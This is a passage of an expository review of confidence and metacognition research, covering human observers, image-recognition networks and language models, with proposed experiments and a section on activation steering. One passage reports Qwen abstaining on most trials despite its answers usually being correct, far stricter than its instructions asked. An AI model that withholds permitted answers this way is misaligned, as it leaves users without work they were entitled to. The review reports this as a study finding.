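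Greater separation and spread therefore can't fully explain the human results. Shekhar and Rahnev suggest that people give less weight to extreme colours, but they did not test whether building this robust averaging into a network would reverse the result. They also warn that a mismatch between people and networks does not show which mechanism the network is missing, because the two may process the images differently from the start. They could not test the moving dots that lowered confidence in Spence's later work, because the networks take still images.

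A second disagreement concerns confidence in errors. *Stimulus reliability but not boundary distance manipulations violate the folded-X pattern* (Xue, Fung and Rahnev, 2026) compares two ways of making it easier to judge the tilt of a grating. One is to raise the grating's contrast, which makes its tilt easier to see. The other is to tilt it further from the 45° boundary between the two answers, which makes it easier to classify but no clearer.

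Increasing the grating's tilt or contrast made people more confident when they were right. When they were wrong, greater tilt lowered their confidence, as in the folded-X pattern, but higher contrast raised it. A second experiment, with moving dots, gave similar trends, although the effects on errors just missed significance. The researchers then trained 30 copies of a four-layer network on the gratings and measured confidence as the distance of the output score from zero. The networks produced the folded X for both tilt and contrast. Higher contrast lowered confidence in errors in 29 of the 30 copies, and greater tilt lowered it in all 30.

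Xue and colleagues conclude that human confidence involves extra mechanisms that standard networks lack. For example, people may notice when a grating is clear, treat the trial as easy and give a higher rating even when they are wrong. When they reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people knew the difficulty in advance, the folded X disappeared, but confidence in errors did not clearly rise as the stimuli got easier. Noticing the difficulty may therefore be only part of the explanation.

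The gap may also reflect how well the networks had learned the task. Rausch and Zehetleitner showed in simulations that an ideal observer who can tell that a trial is easy may be more confident even in errors. A perfectly trained network with a single output would use the contrast in the same way.

The 30 networks behaved as if their scores were closer to the raw evidence, without a full adjustment for contrast. They had gone through their roughly 14,000 training images only twice, and longer training might have produced the human pattern with no additional mechanism. The test images were also quite different from the ones people saw. To bring the networks' accuracy near the human level, the researchers used tilts of only 0.05° to 0.21° from the boundary, while the average person judged tilts of about 1° to 4.5°.

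### Training a network to rate its own answers

*Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* (Webb, Miyoshi and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that learned to report confidence, unlike Shekhar and Rahnev's. Each network had a series of shared layers followed by two outputs, one for the answer and one for the probability that the answer was correct. During training, the target for the second output was 1 after a correct answer and 0 after an error. The researchers trained 100 copies on handwritten digits and 100 on small photographs of ten kinds of object.

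Another set of networks judged the tilt of gratings and learned from rewards, much as Fetsch's monkeys did. The networks could either answer, earning 1 if right and nothing if wrong, or opt out for a smaller, certain reward. The researchers took a lower opt-out rate to mean higher confidence.

All three sets showed the bias in both main versions of the overall-strength experiment. In the first version, the researchers doubled the noise and searched for a contrast that kept accuracy the same, at about 55% with ten possible answers or 75% with two. The networks were more confident, or opted out less often, when the images had higher contrast and more noise. In the second version, the researchers laid one image over another, for example a 4 over a 6, and took the network's answer as its judgement of which image had more contrast. The networks had only seen one digit at a time in training. They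 were more confident when both digits had high contrast, although accuracy was the same.

Webb and colleagues argue that this happens because the second output learned to predict accuracy on the training images, and what it learned does not carry over to the test. Contrast varied widely during training, and high-contrast digits were usually easier to recognise, so high contrast was a good sign that the answer was right. The experiment removes this connection by making the high-contrast images just as hard as the low-contrast ones.

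They tested the idea by changing the training images for the digit networks:

| What varied in the training images | Difference in confidence between strong and weak test images |
|---|---|
| Contrast and noise, independently | 0.05 higher for strong |
| Contrast only | 0.27 higher for strong |
| Noise only | Higher for weak |
| Contrast and noise together, in a fixed ratio | No reliable difference (p = 0.31) |

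When only noise varied in training, the noise level was the best guide to accuracy, so the networks were less confident about the noisier images, which were also the strong ones. When contrast and noise kept a fixed ratio in training, as they do in the experiment, contrast was no longer a useful guide and the bias disappeared. This is good evidence for the explanation, because changing the supposed cause reversed the effect in the first case and removed it in the second. Some of the large difference in the second row may come from testing those networks at noise levels they had not been trained on.

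If human confidence works similarly, people should lose the bias after enough practice with stimuli of matched difficulty and feedback on their ratings. There is some support for this from the experiment by Maniscalco's group, in which feedback on the ratings largely removed the dissociation between d′ and meta-d′.

Webb and colleagues tested whether the networks' confidence was close to the best possible for their training. They used a separate network to compress each training image into two numbers. When plotted, the images of each digit formed an elongated cloud, and the clouds for two digits pointed about 51° apart on average. An ideal observer model based on the shapes of these clouds showed the same bias as the trained networks. It accounted for 89% of the variation in their confidence across combinations of two contrasts, compared with 82% for the positive-evidence computation and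 42% for the difference between contrasts.

The positive-evidence rule therefore describes these networks quite well even though nobody built it into them, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring the rule from human ratings. When contrast was fixed during training, the clouds were only 11° apart, so variation in contrast mostly caused the larger angle between them.

This account is compatible with variance neglect. Shekhar and Rahnev note that stronger stimuli also increased the separation and spread of the evidence in Webb's networks. Variance neglect describes how the same cutoffs lead to higher confidence, and the training images help explain why the network has those cutoffs.

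### One variable or two?

A network with a trained confidence output could have learned a second-order strategy. Webb and colleagues looked for one in networks that chose between two digits, by examining the shared layer just before the two outputs. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most. Two directions accounted for more than 97% of the variation.

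Activity along the first direction predicted the network's answer almost perfectly, and activity along the second predicted its confidence. But the second was close to the absolute value of the first (R² = 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match). In effect, the network computed x for its choice and the distance of x from zero for its confidence, as the first-order account proposes, even though training had rewarded it for judging its own answers. Because the match was imperfect, the second direction might contain a little more information about accuracy, but the absolute value of the first was enough to reproduce the bias.

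A single output layer can only add and subtract activations before its final step, so it can't compute the absolute value of the decision variable x, and earlier layers have to supply it. A researcher who found units that tracked confidence regardless of the network's answer might therefore mistake them for a separate evaluation system, when they are another form of the decision variable.

Webb and colleagues also repeated the analysis used on the brain recordings for faces and houses, in which opposing evidence helped predict people's choices but not their confidence. They trained a program to read the evidence for each digit from the activations of all the layers together, more than 11,000 units, and got a result similar to the one from the brain. But when they used only the last shared layer, opposing evidence improved the predictions of both choice and confidence. The original brain result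 could therefore come from mixing signals from many stages of processing, so it does not establish that people ignore opposing evidence.

### Simulated pulses and lesions

Webb and colleagues imitated a TMS pulse to the visual cortex by adding random noise to the activations in the first layer. As they increased the noise, d′ fell and confidence rose, as in the 2012 experiment by Rahnev's group.

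The simulation shows that noise early in processing is enough to produce both effects. It is weaker evidence on whether people fail to adjust to the noise, because the researchers had stopped training the network, so it could not adjust, unlike the people in the 2012 experiment. A real pulse also disturbs a patch of cortex that is not precisely known, at one moment in a decision, while the simulated noise affected a whole layer of a network whose processing does not unfold over time.

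To imitate a pulse to the prefrontal cortex, the researchers added noise to the last shared layer instead. This lowered meta-d′ more than d′, as Rounis and colleagues had reported in people. This can happen, for example, when some of the noise affects the activity that determines the confidence output but not the activity that determines the answer. The confidence ratings are then based on noisier evidence than the answers are, even though no separate process for evaluating decisions has broken down. The comparison with people is also weak because the later theta-burst experiments did not reproduce the human result.

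When the researchers damaged the last shared layer, they could not impair confidence without also impairing the answers. In humans and monkeys, damage to some brain areas can impair confidence alone. The network's units that predicted answers were mixed with those that predicted confidence, and nothing in training encouraged them to form separate areas. The layer is therefore a poor model of the prefrontal cortex, even though adding noise to it lowered meta-d′.

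To simulate blindsight, Webb and colleagues multiplied every activation in the first layer by 0.01, leaving a faint signal to represent the visual pathways that survive damage to V1. The networks kept much of their d′, but their confidence fell and their meta-d′ dropped to about zero. They set the confidence cutoffs separately for damaged and intact networks, so low ratings alone can't explain the drop in meta-d′.

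A weaker signal could spare the answers but not the ratings because these networks contain fixed offsets, which matter more when the signal is weak. With so little input, most units may no longer switch between their high and low states, and the later layers would then respond to the signal roughly linearly. A linear response can preserve the sign of x but can't supply the absolute value of x that confidence needs. If every later quantity instead shrank to a hundredth of its size, large scores would still be larger than small ones, and the ratings would still separate right answers from wrong ones.

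Researchers could test this explanation in the damaged networks. If the explanation holds, a confidence output that rises linearly with x would be higher for correct answers than for wrong ones when the network answers "right", but lower when it answers "left". The two effects would roughly cancel, leaving an overall meta-d′ near zero.

The damaged networks also differ from the patient GY in several ways. GY bet equally often on his blind and sighted sides, while the networks' confidence fell sharply. His bets on the blind side may have kept some relation to his accuracy, although Webb and colleagues report that their model can also produce a meta-d′ above zero. In patients, the remaining signals probably bypass V1, but in the networks they still passed through the damaged layer. The networks also had no output for whether a stimulus was seen, so the simulation models confidence but not visual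 awareness.

### Attention as a gain on features

Multiplying activations by a number is also a simple way to model attention. An experimenter could show a network two gratings and multiply the activations for one location by a gain g greater than 1, leaving the image unchanged. Shekhar and Rahnev did not test attention, which they considered harder to apply to these networks than changes in the stimulus.

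Such a test can easily produce an uninformative result. In a network with simple units and no fixed offsets, doubling all the activations in one layer doubles the final score. Every answer stays the same, but a score of 1 becomes 2 and confidence rises from 73% to 88%. Confidence rises without a change in accuracy only because the formula for confidence depends on the size of the score.

In people, attention usually improves accuracy as well. A gain can do this if more noise enters later in the network, because it strengthens the signal relative to that noise. A standard network has no later noise, so the experimenter would have to add some. A gain could also improve accuracy if the unattended grating interfered with the judgement, because it would reduce that grating's relative influence.

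A network experiment that modelled attention only as a gain would not test the explanation that Rahnev and colleagues gave in 2011. Their explanation requires attention to make the evidence less variable, but a gain amplifies any noise already in the evidence along with the signal. With a gain and fixed cutoffs, attended stimuli would tend to get higher confidence, not lower. To test the 2011 explanation, the experimenter would have to reduce the noise at the attended location and then match accuracy by raising the contrast at the unattended location.

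### Networks with a second-order stage

More than a decade before the experiments by Shekhar, Rahnev and Webb, researchers had built networks with a separate stage for judging answers. Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2010) built such networks to model the betting experiments of Persaud, McLeod and Cowey, including the one with GY. Their paper, *Know thyself*, developed an approach sketched in *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007).

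In the blindsight simulation, a first network learned to reproduce its input pattern, and its most active output unit gave the location of the stimulus. A second network received the difference between each input and the corresponding output, which shows the first network's errors. It learned from feedback to place a high wager when the first network was right and a low wager when it was wrong. The second network's wagers depend on how well the first network's output fits the input, whereas an observer in signal detection theory bets high when the evidence is strong.

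Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 copies of the network, then tested them on the original patterns and on noisier versions. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 80.0% and 78.5%, but the share of advantageous wagers (high wagers on correct answers and low wagers on errors) fell from 66% to 48.5%. The researchers considered this a good match to blindsight.

Their published counts also show how often high wagers followed each kind of answer, which gives a different picture:

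| | High wagers after correct answers | High wagers after errors |
|---|---|---|
| Networks, original patterns | 63% | 23% |
| Networks, noisier patterns | 37% | 9% |
| GY, clearly visible stimuli | 80% | 20% |
| GY, faint stimuli on the blind side | 16% | 23% |

Noisier patterns mainly made the networks bet high less often, which lowers the share of advantageous wagers when most answers are correct. The networks still bet high about four times as often after correct answers as after errors, so their wagers contained plenty of information about accuracy. GY's bets on faint stimuli did not separate correct answers from errors in this way. The simulation therefore matches his low share of advantageous bets but does not reproduce his apparent lack of insight.

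Another of their simulations comes closer to showing a general ability to evaluate answers. The researchers trained the wagering stage on random patterns, then reset the first network and trained it, but not the wagering stage, on strings of letters that followed an artificial grammar. After the first network had trained briefly on the new task, the wagering stage bet high on 51% of correct answers and only 30% of errors. What it had learned about judging the first network therefore worked, to some extent, on new material. Webb's group did not test whether a trained confidence output could transfer to a new task in this way.

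The design works because the first network's task is to copy its input, so the second network can check the copy against the original. A left-or-right judgement has no original to compare with the answer. The researchers had the same problem when they simulated a card game in which the network learned whether it had won only after choosing, so they had the second network take the first one's internal activations as input instead. When they slowed the second network's learning, good wagers appeared later than good choices, as they do in people who have not been asked to think about their strategy.

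## Separating confidence from task difficulty in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a raw score, called a logit. If a question has two answers, A and B, an experimenter can read both logits just before the model answers and subtract one from the other. The sign of this logit difference shows which answer the model favours. Its size is a measure of confidence, like the final score of an image-recognition network.

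Language models can also state how sure they are, or decline to answer. All of these signals tend to indicate more confidence on easy questions, which models also answer more accurately. Experimenters therefore have to hold difficulty constant to find out whether a signal reflects the model's internal evidence on a particular question.

### Four signals of confidence

A logit difference of 3 means 95% confidence by the usual formula, but the model may be right much less often than that. Researchers therefore divide the logits by a constant, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a separate set of questions. If the constant is 3, the same answer gets a calibrated answer probability of 73%. With two possible answers, this probability separates right answers from wrong ones exactly as well as the logit difference does.

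Verbal confidence, the rating a model gives when asked how confident it is, is a coarse measure. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, cites work in which more than 78% of ratings on a scale from 0 to 100 fell on three round numbers. Verbal confidence also depends on how people ask for it. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt's tone can raise stated confidence and weaken its link to the model's internal probabilities.

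A model's confidence ratings for competing answers may be inconsistent with each other. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models rated four answers to a question, only one of which could be right, so the ratings should have totalled at most 100%. They totalled 198% to 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they appeared as a user's.

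Abstention works like the sure reward in the monkey experiments, because the model can withhold an answer it is unsure of. The abstention rate depends on the instructions as well as on confidence, so looking at which answers a model withholds is more useful than counting them.

Meta-d′ suits only some of these experiments because, as Cacioli points out, it requires a choice between two alternatives, which an open-ended factual question does not offer. If a researcher treats "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of answers and ratings, and their ratio is close to 1 whatever the model does. Many researchers instead use AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 0.5 at chance.

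### Irrelevant details in place of noise

Dharshan Kumaran of Google DeepMind has led several of the experiments most similar to those done on people. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that can read images on simple perceptual tasks. The models judged which of two noisy patches had more contrast, which of two circles was larger, or whether a shape was more angular or more round.

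As with the image-recognition networks, identical images produce identical outputs, so the researchers varied details irrelevant to the correct answer. In the contrast task, for example, they drew new random noise for every image while controlling the difference in contrast. This variation changed the logit difference between images with the same stimulus strength.

The researchers used four tests. As the stimulus increasingly favours one answer, the model should choose that answer more often, and the logit difference should shift steadily towards it. Among images of equal strength, answers with larger logit differences should be correct more often. Finally, the size of the logit difference should show the folded-X pattern.

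Qwen 2.5 7B, the model studied most closely, passed all four tests in all three tasks. In the contrast task, stimulus strength alone separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.864, compared with 0.907 for the logit difference and 0.926 for the two together. For each unit increase in stimulus strength, the logit difference grew by 8.08 on correct trials and shrank by 1.11 on errors.

The logit difference therefore contains information about individual trials that the experimenter's measure of difficulty does not. A first-order account predicts this.

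A simple preference for one answer can also pass the last two tests. Qwen was biased against answering "below" in the circle task, and would have chosen it only about 12.5% of the time for circles of equal size. Suppose the logit difference is the lower circle's size minus the upper circle's size, minus 2, where positive values favour "below". If the lower circle is larger by 1 unit, the logit difference is −1, which gives a wrong answer with a confidence of 1. If the upper circle is larger by 1 unit, it is −3, which gives a correct answer with a confidence of 3. When the size difference grows to 1.5, confidence falls to 0.5 for the error and rises to 3.5 for the correct answer. This produces a folded X without any nuisance variation.

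The contrast task gives cleaner evidence for Qwen because Qwen showed little bias there. In the shape task, the researchers avoided the problem of bias by measuring evidence strength from each model's own boundary between angular and round. But "correct" then means only that an answer agreed with the model's usual boundary. Gemma 3 12B had a strong bias in the circle task, so they repeated the third test relative to the model's own point of indifference, and the result held.

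### Where the folded X was missing

In the contrast task, Gemma 3's confidence in errors stayed flat as the stimulus got stronger. The researchers left out Gemma 4 12B's results for the circles because the model was right only 50.9% of the time. Gemini Flash 3, which reasons in text before answering, showed the full pattern for contrast. The researchers stopped its reasoning 90% of the way through and asked for an answer, so that they could read its logits before the values became too extreme.

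Qwen and Gemini then answered questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects, such as whether two groups contained the same number. The researchers blurred the images to make the task harder. Adding the logit difference to the amount of blur still improved predictions of whether an answer was correct, raising AUROC by 0.029 to 0.072. As the images got clearer, confidence rose on correct trials but stayed roughly flat or rose slightly on errors.

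Kumaran and colleagues do not count this against their account, because blur removes information without favouring either answer, so it is unclear what pattern to expect. Blur is also visible, and Rausch and Zehetleitner's simulations showed that an observer who can tell how hard a trial is does not necessarily produce a folded X. This defence is fair, but it also means that finding the pattern supports their account less than it would if the pattern's absence counted as a failure.

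The researchers also tested memory by asking which of two cities had more people. Qwen was right on 61.8% of 50,000 pairs. The true ratio of the populations predicted individual answers poorly, presumably because the information the model retrieves about a city varies in ways the ratio doesn't capture. The logit difference still predicted correctness among pairs with similar ratios, and it showed the folded X. The same pattern was sharper in Gemma 3. Qwen was again biased, this time towards option A, so a preference for the first option may partly explain the pattern.

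### Answering or abstaining

In another experiment, the researchers showed Qwen its own answers from the contrast task. It could pass each answer on to the user or abstain. They told it to abstain if the answer had less than a 60% chance of being right. The answers it passed on were right 99.95% of the time, compared with 92.2% for all its answers.

Qwen abstained on 87.7% of trials, although 91.2% of the answers it withheld were correct. It applied a much stricter standard than the instructions called for, so the answers it did give were very likely to be correct. The logit difference predicted abstention better than stimulus strength did (AUROC 0.840 against 0.796), and using both raised the AUROC only to 0.843.

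Qwen's decisions matched a rule that submits only the answers with the largest logit differences on 91.6% of trials, but two unrelated policies that each abstained 87.7% of the time would agree on about 78% of trials. Accuracy was close to its ceiling for large logit differences, so choosing somewhat different answers would have reduced it only slightly.

Factual questions give a similar result. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) analyses 11,000 trials in which a model could abstain. On a measure of fit where higher is better, the instructed threshold alone scored 0.105. Adding question difficulty raised this to 0.141, and adding confidence instead raised it to 0.241. With confidence already included, difficulty added only 0.001.

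### A probability or raw evidence?

The logit difference could pass all four tests even if it represents raw evidence that the model has not adjusted for reliability, rather than the probability of being right. At any one level of reliability, more evidence means a higher probability of being right, so the two measures rank the trials in the same order and produce the same four results.

Kumaran and colleagues varied only stimulus strength, and they acknowledge that separating the two possibilities would require varying reliability independently. The experimenter would then compare trials with the same logit difference but different reliability.

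Suppose the internal evidence x has means of −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1 for reliable stimuli and 2 for unreliable ones. The log odds of being right are then 2x for reliable stimuli and x/2 for unreliable ones.

| What the logit difference represents | Accuracy when it equals 1, reliable stimuli | Accuracy when it equals 1, unreliable stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence, x | 88% | 62% |
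| Log odds of being right | 73% | 73% |

If the logit difference already allows for reliability, a given difference should go with the same accuracy at every level of reliability. If it is raw evidence, accuracy at a given difference should fall as the stimuli become less reliable. Confidence in Shekhar and Rahnev's image-recognition networks behaved more like raw evidence, because strong stimuli raised confidence but not accuracy. The experimenter could test this in the contrast task by crossing several differences in contrast with several amounts of added noise.

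A text version could use statements from sources with known accuracy. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026), a statement from a source that is right with probability r should change the log odds between two possible answers by ln[r/(1 − r)]. The change is 2.2 for a source that is right 90% of the time and 0.4 for one that is right 60% of the time. The sources' actual accuracy would have to match the accuracy given in the prompt, or accuracy at a given logit difference could not be interpreted.

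### Stated confidence and later commitment

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared verbal confidence with the calibrated answer probability. Four models answered multiple-choice questions from two sets without written reasoning and rated their confidence. Later they saw each answer again and either committed to it or abstained. The models had no information about this later choice when they gave their ratings.

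For each signal, Kumaran calculated one AUROC for predicting commitment and another for predicting correctness, then subtracted the second from the first. A positive gap means that the signal predicts commitment better than correctness. For ratings on a labelled scale, the gap was at least 0.05 in all eight combinations of model and question set, with a median of 0.13. For answer probability, the median gap was 0.02.

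Confidence can predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even in a first-order observer. If the observer abstains whenever the evidence is too close to zero, its confidence predicts abstention perfectly. It predicts correctness less well because noise sometimes puts strong evidence on the wrong side. Verbal confidence could therefore be just a noisy estimate of correctness that also drives the model's choice to answer or abstain.

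To test this, Kumaran removed from each signal the part it shared with the other and examined what was left:

| Remaining part of | Median AUROC for correctness | Median AUROC for commitment or abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Verbal confidence | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Answer probability | 0.69 | 0.63 |

After accounting for answer probability, the remaining variation in verbal confidence barely predicted correctness but still predicted commitment. This result assumes that answer probability is a good proxy for the evidence about correctness, which is reasonable here because it was the best predictor of correctness.

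The gap also appeared in 15 of 16 combinations with four models that reason before answering. The comparison with answer probability is weaker for these models. Verbal confidence predicted correctness better than answer probability in four of the seven cases where Kumaran had both measures, probably because a reasoning model has resolved most of its uncertainty before it answers.

Verbal confidence therefore depends on something besides the evidence behind the choice. Kumaran compares this to a second-order account, but the extra part does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, as a useful evaluation of the answer would. It might reflect a general caution about certain kinds of question, which would lower the confidence rating and make the model less likely to commit to an answer. Activation steering gives a more direct test of whether the same internal state affects both confidence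 ratings and commitment.

### More evidence for both answers, in text

The overall-strength manipulation is easy to adapt to text. Suppose several witnesses say which of two invented ships reached port first. Each witness is right 60% of the time, independently of the others. In the short version, four witnesses name one ship and one names the other. In the long version, the counts are 12 and 9.

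Each witness's statement multiplies the odds in favour of the ship they name by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Opposing statements cancel out, so in both versions a lead of three gives odds of 1.5³, or 3.4 to 1, and an ideal observer should be 77% confident. The experimenter would choose the true answer at random, generate the statements from it, and keep only the trials with the required counts, so that the ideal observer would also be right 77% of the time.

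A real model may count 21 statements less accurately than five. The experimenter should therefore measure accuracy and, if necessary, widen the lead in the long version until accuracy is the same in both versions. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) states the relevant standard, that a change in evidence should move confidence as much as it moves the chance of success.

Before any such adjustment, the main hypotheses predict the following:

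| What confidence depends on | Short version | Long version | Confidence in the long version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total number of statements | 5 | 21 | Higher |
| Statements for the chosen answer | 4 | 12 | Higher |
| The lead, with variance neglect | 3 | 3, but noisier | Higher |
| The lead, with correct allowance for noise | 3 | 3 | Same, if accuracy is equal |
| Share of statements for the chosen answer | 80% | 57% | Lower |

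Three of these explanations predict a rise in confidence, so the experiment needs more conditions to distinguish them. Adding neutral sentences should also raise confidence if only the amount of text matters. Removing opposing statements should make no difference if confidence depends only on support for the chosen answer. If the cause is variance neglect, the logit differences should be more spread out in the long version, as they were in the image-recognition networks.

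A model might also assign some probability to neither ship having arrived, or to nobody being able to tell. More statements about both ships would lower that probability, as in the explanation by Kozyra and colleagues. This would raise the total probability of answers A and B without necessarily changing the difference between their logits, so the experimenter should record both the total probability and the logit difference.

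Verbal confidence might rise while the logit difference stays the same. That would separate the two signals, but it would not show that the model had evaluated its answer, because the model could base its rating on the number of statements in the prompt. Better evidence of a second-order process would be ratings that distinguish right answers from wrong ones among trials with the same statements and the same logit difference.

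### The nearest existing tests

Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Same Answer, Different Future*. They gave models either a written-out record of coin flips or a summary of the counts. The proportion of heads stayed the same while the number of flips ranged from 8 to 64. They then added new flips and measured how far the model's estimate moved, since a belief based on 64 flips should move less than one based on 8. They did not ask the models to report their confidence.

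Across nine open-weight models, 64 coin flips had as much influence as 20 to 53 new flips when they were listed one by one, and as much as 9 to 151 when they were summarized. In the three smallest models, a summary of 64 flips had only 0.8 to 1.7 times as much influence as a summary of 8 when the question was about the next toss. When three larger models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts, and the 64 flips had as much influence as 58 to 67 new ones in either form. The witness experiment should therefore present evidence both as separate statements and as totals, with and without written reasoning.

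Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, varied conflicting evidence and measured confidence. GPT-4.1-nano read 45 invented medical cases and decided whether each patient's symptoms came from Alzheimer-type decline or depression. Missing information lowered its stated confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information made no reliable difference (p = 0.94). For moderately strong Alzheimer's cases with conflicting signs, the model was right 44% of the time but stated 73% confidence. These figures come from only nine trials, and Nazzal did not match accuracy between conditions.

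In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), more credible and specific evidence raised verbal confidence without always improving accuracy. This separates confidence from accuracy, but the evidence favoured one answer and differed in quality, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when the evidence for competing answers gets stronger together.

*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) also comes close to separating confidence from difficulty. Models chose the larger of two numbers, and the four most capable were right at least 99.9% of the time. Logit differences were larger when the two numbers had different numbers of digits, even when the ratio between them was the same. But accuracy was too close to its ceiling to show whether the pairs were equally difficult, so those with different numbers of digits may have been easier.

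### What else changes with the number of statements

A longer prompt can raise confidence by itself. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) reports that models gave the top confidence rating more often when a problem came with additional context. In *IRB* (2026), retrieving more documents led to more right answers and more wrong ones, because models abstained less often. Adding neutral sentences to the shorter version of a prompt can match its length to the longer one, but those sentences may also affect confidence, so the experiment also needs the short version without them.

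The order of the evidence also matters. *When Evidence Conflicts* (2026) gave models a document supporting the correct answer, then added one supporting a wrong answer. The average margin in favour of the correct answer fell by 2.40 when the added document was placed second and by 3.79 when it was placed first. The experimenter should shuffle the order of the witnesses and swap which ship is option A.

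Repetition is another problem because a model may not treat 12 similar sentences as independent statements. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that for Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrases of a document lost their influence faster than distinct documents did, although some smaller models gave paraphrases more weight. The prompt should describe the witnesses as independent and vary the wording of their statements.

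Invented ships remove most prior knowledge, but a model may still assign one name a higher probability. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measures each model's belief with no evidence, then tracks how it changes as up to 16 pieces are added. The same baseline would show how much of the final logit difference came from the witnesses.

### Advice for and against an answer

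An earlier experiment suggests that more evidence on both sides might make a language model less confident. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. Each model then received advice from a fictitious second model, along with the second model's stated accuracy. In one condition, the researchers hid the first model's own initial answer from it.

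One study compared changes in Gemma 3 12B's calibrated answer probability with those of an ideal observer. When the model's first answer was hidden from it, advice against that answer had 2.58 times as much effect as it would have had on the ideal observer, while supporting advice had 1.095 times as much. Someone who used only the evidence for their choice would instead respond more to supporting advice than to opposing advice.

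Part of this difference may arise because the changes are measured in probabilities rather than log odds. Suppose a model is 80% confident and the adviser is right 70% of the time. An ideal observer would rise to 90% if the adviser agreed and fall to 63% if the adviser disagreed. A model that gave all advice twice its proper weight in log odds would move to 96% and 42%, changes about 1.5 and 2.2 times as large as the ideal observer's. Equal overweighting can therefore look unequal, but it would not explain why supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect.

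Gemma also used the adviser's stated accuracy, but not correctly. An ideal observer would switch answers when the adviser is more likely to be right than its own first answer.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Ideal observer switches if its confidence is below | Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the adviser is no better than a coin toss, so its advice should have no effect. The researchers assigned the advice without regard to the truth, so this experiment could not show whether the same logit difference goes with the same accuracy. The reliability test is still needed for that.

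If opposing statements also outweigh supporting ones when a model reads them before answering, adding equal numbers of both should lower its confidence. But models may treat advice against an answer they have already given as criticism, and the researchers suggest that training on human preferences may make models defer too much to criticism.

Showing Gemma its own first answer made it overconfident. With no advice, its confidence was 21 percentage points higher than an ideal observer's. Gemma wasn't just copying the answer it was shown. In an easy task, it changed that answer 74.5% of the time when the researchers had substituted a wrong one, compared with 8.8% when the answer was its own.

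In Fleming and Daw's second-order model, an answer can also change confidence, but only because the choice and the rating draw on partly different evidence. Gemma still had the question, so its own answer should have added little information. Another model's answer could have added more, yet when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model of similar size, showing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to switch.

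## Changing a language model's activations while its input stays fixed

Activation steering is the nearest counterpart to brain stimulation in a language model. The experimenter keeps the prompt the same and adds a chosen vector to the model's activations partway through its processing. If the model's stated confidence then changes, the prompt can't explain the change. Steering is also more precise than magnetic brain stimulation, because the experimenter knows exactly which activations changed and by how much.

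### How steering works

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and updates that vector at every layer. To steer the model, the experimenter replaces the vector r for a token at one layer with

r + αv

where v is the steering vector and α sets its strength. To find a vector for confidence, researchers usually record r on questions where the model was confident and on others where it was not, then subtract one average from the other:

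v = average r (high confidence) − average r (low confidence)

Adding v should raise the model's confidence, and subtracting it should lower it.

The result depends on where v is added, which answers it was built from, and how large it is. Researchers have to add v at a layer where the model has already computed the relevant information but has not finished using it. They also have to choose the token, because these models process text from left to right and a change at one token can affect only that token and later ones. If the confident answers were mostly right and the unconfident ones mostly wrong, v would mix confidence with accuracy, so researchers often build it from correct answers alone. A vector that is too small has no effect, and one that is too large makes the model produce garbled text.

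Almost any large disturbance might change a rating, so the experimenter should also try random vectors of the same length, and try the original vector at neighbouring tokens and with unrelated questions.

Even with these controls, steering has a limit. Suppose the model's answer depends on the sign of a score x and its confidence rating on a score y, and each score is a weighted sum of the activations, x = a · r and y = c · r. Steering changes them to

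x + α(a · v) and y + α(c · v)

If a · v is zero and c · v is not, steering changes the ratings without changing the answers. But y shifts by the same amount on every trial, which has exactly the same effect as moving the confidence cutoffs. Real models are more complicated, but this example shows why steering can establish that an internal state affects confidence without establishing that the state evaluates the answer.

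### Steering after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked for the point at which a model's stated confidence forms. Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, first answered trivia questions. The researchers then showed it each question and the answer it had given in a new prompt, and asked it to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They built a steering vector from 25 correct answers rated very high and 25 rated very low. The vector's length was 6% or 15% of the typical length of the activations.

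Adding the steering vector at the line break right after the answer changed the ratings, most strongly in layers 21 to 25. Adding it at the colon just before the rating also changed them, but in later layers (30 to 35). Adding it at the token after the line break or at the colon before the answer had no effect. The line break comes before the request for a rating, and the model cannot attend to later tokens, so a state that influences the rating must already exist when the answer ends.

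The 15% vector changed the activations more than the researchers' summary suggests. Steered and original activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.993 (1 means the same direction), while about 95% of natural pairs have a similarity of at least 0.998. But the same vector disturbed the next token just as much without affecting the ratings, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the effect on the ratings.

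The researchers also copied the activations at the line break from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the second question's confidence rating, and copying from a high-confidence question to a low-confidence one raised it. Copying between questions with similar confidence had less effect, so the activations at the line break carry information about confidence and not just the content of the answer.

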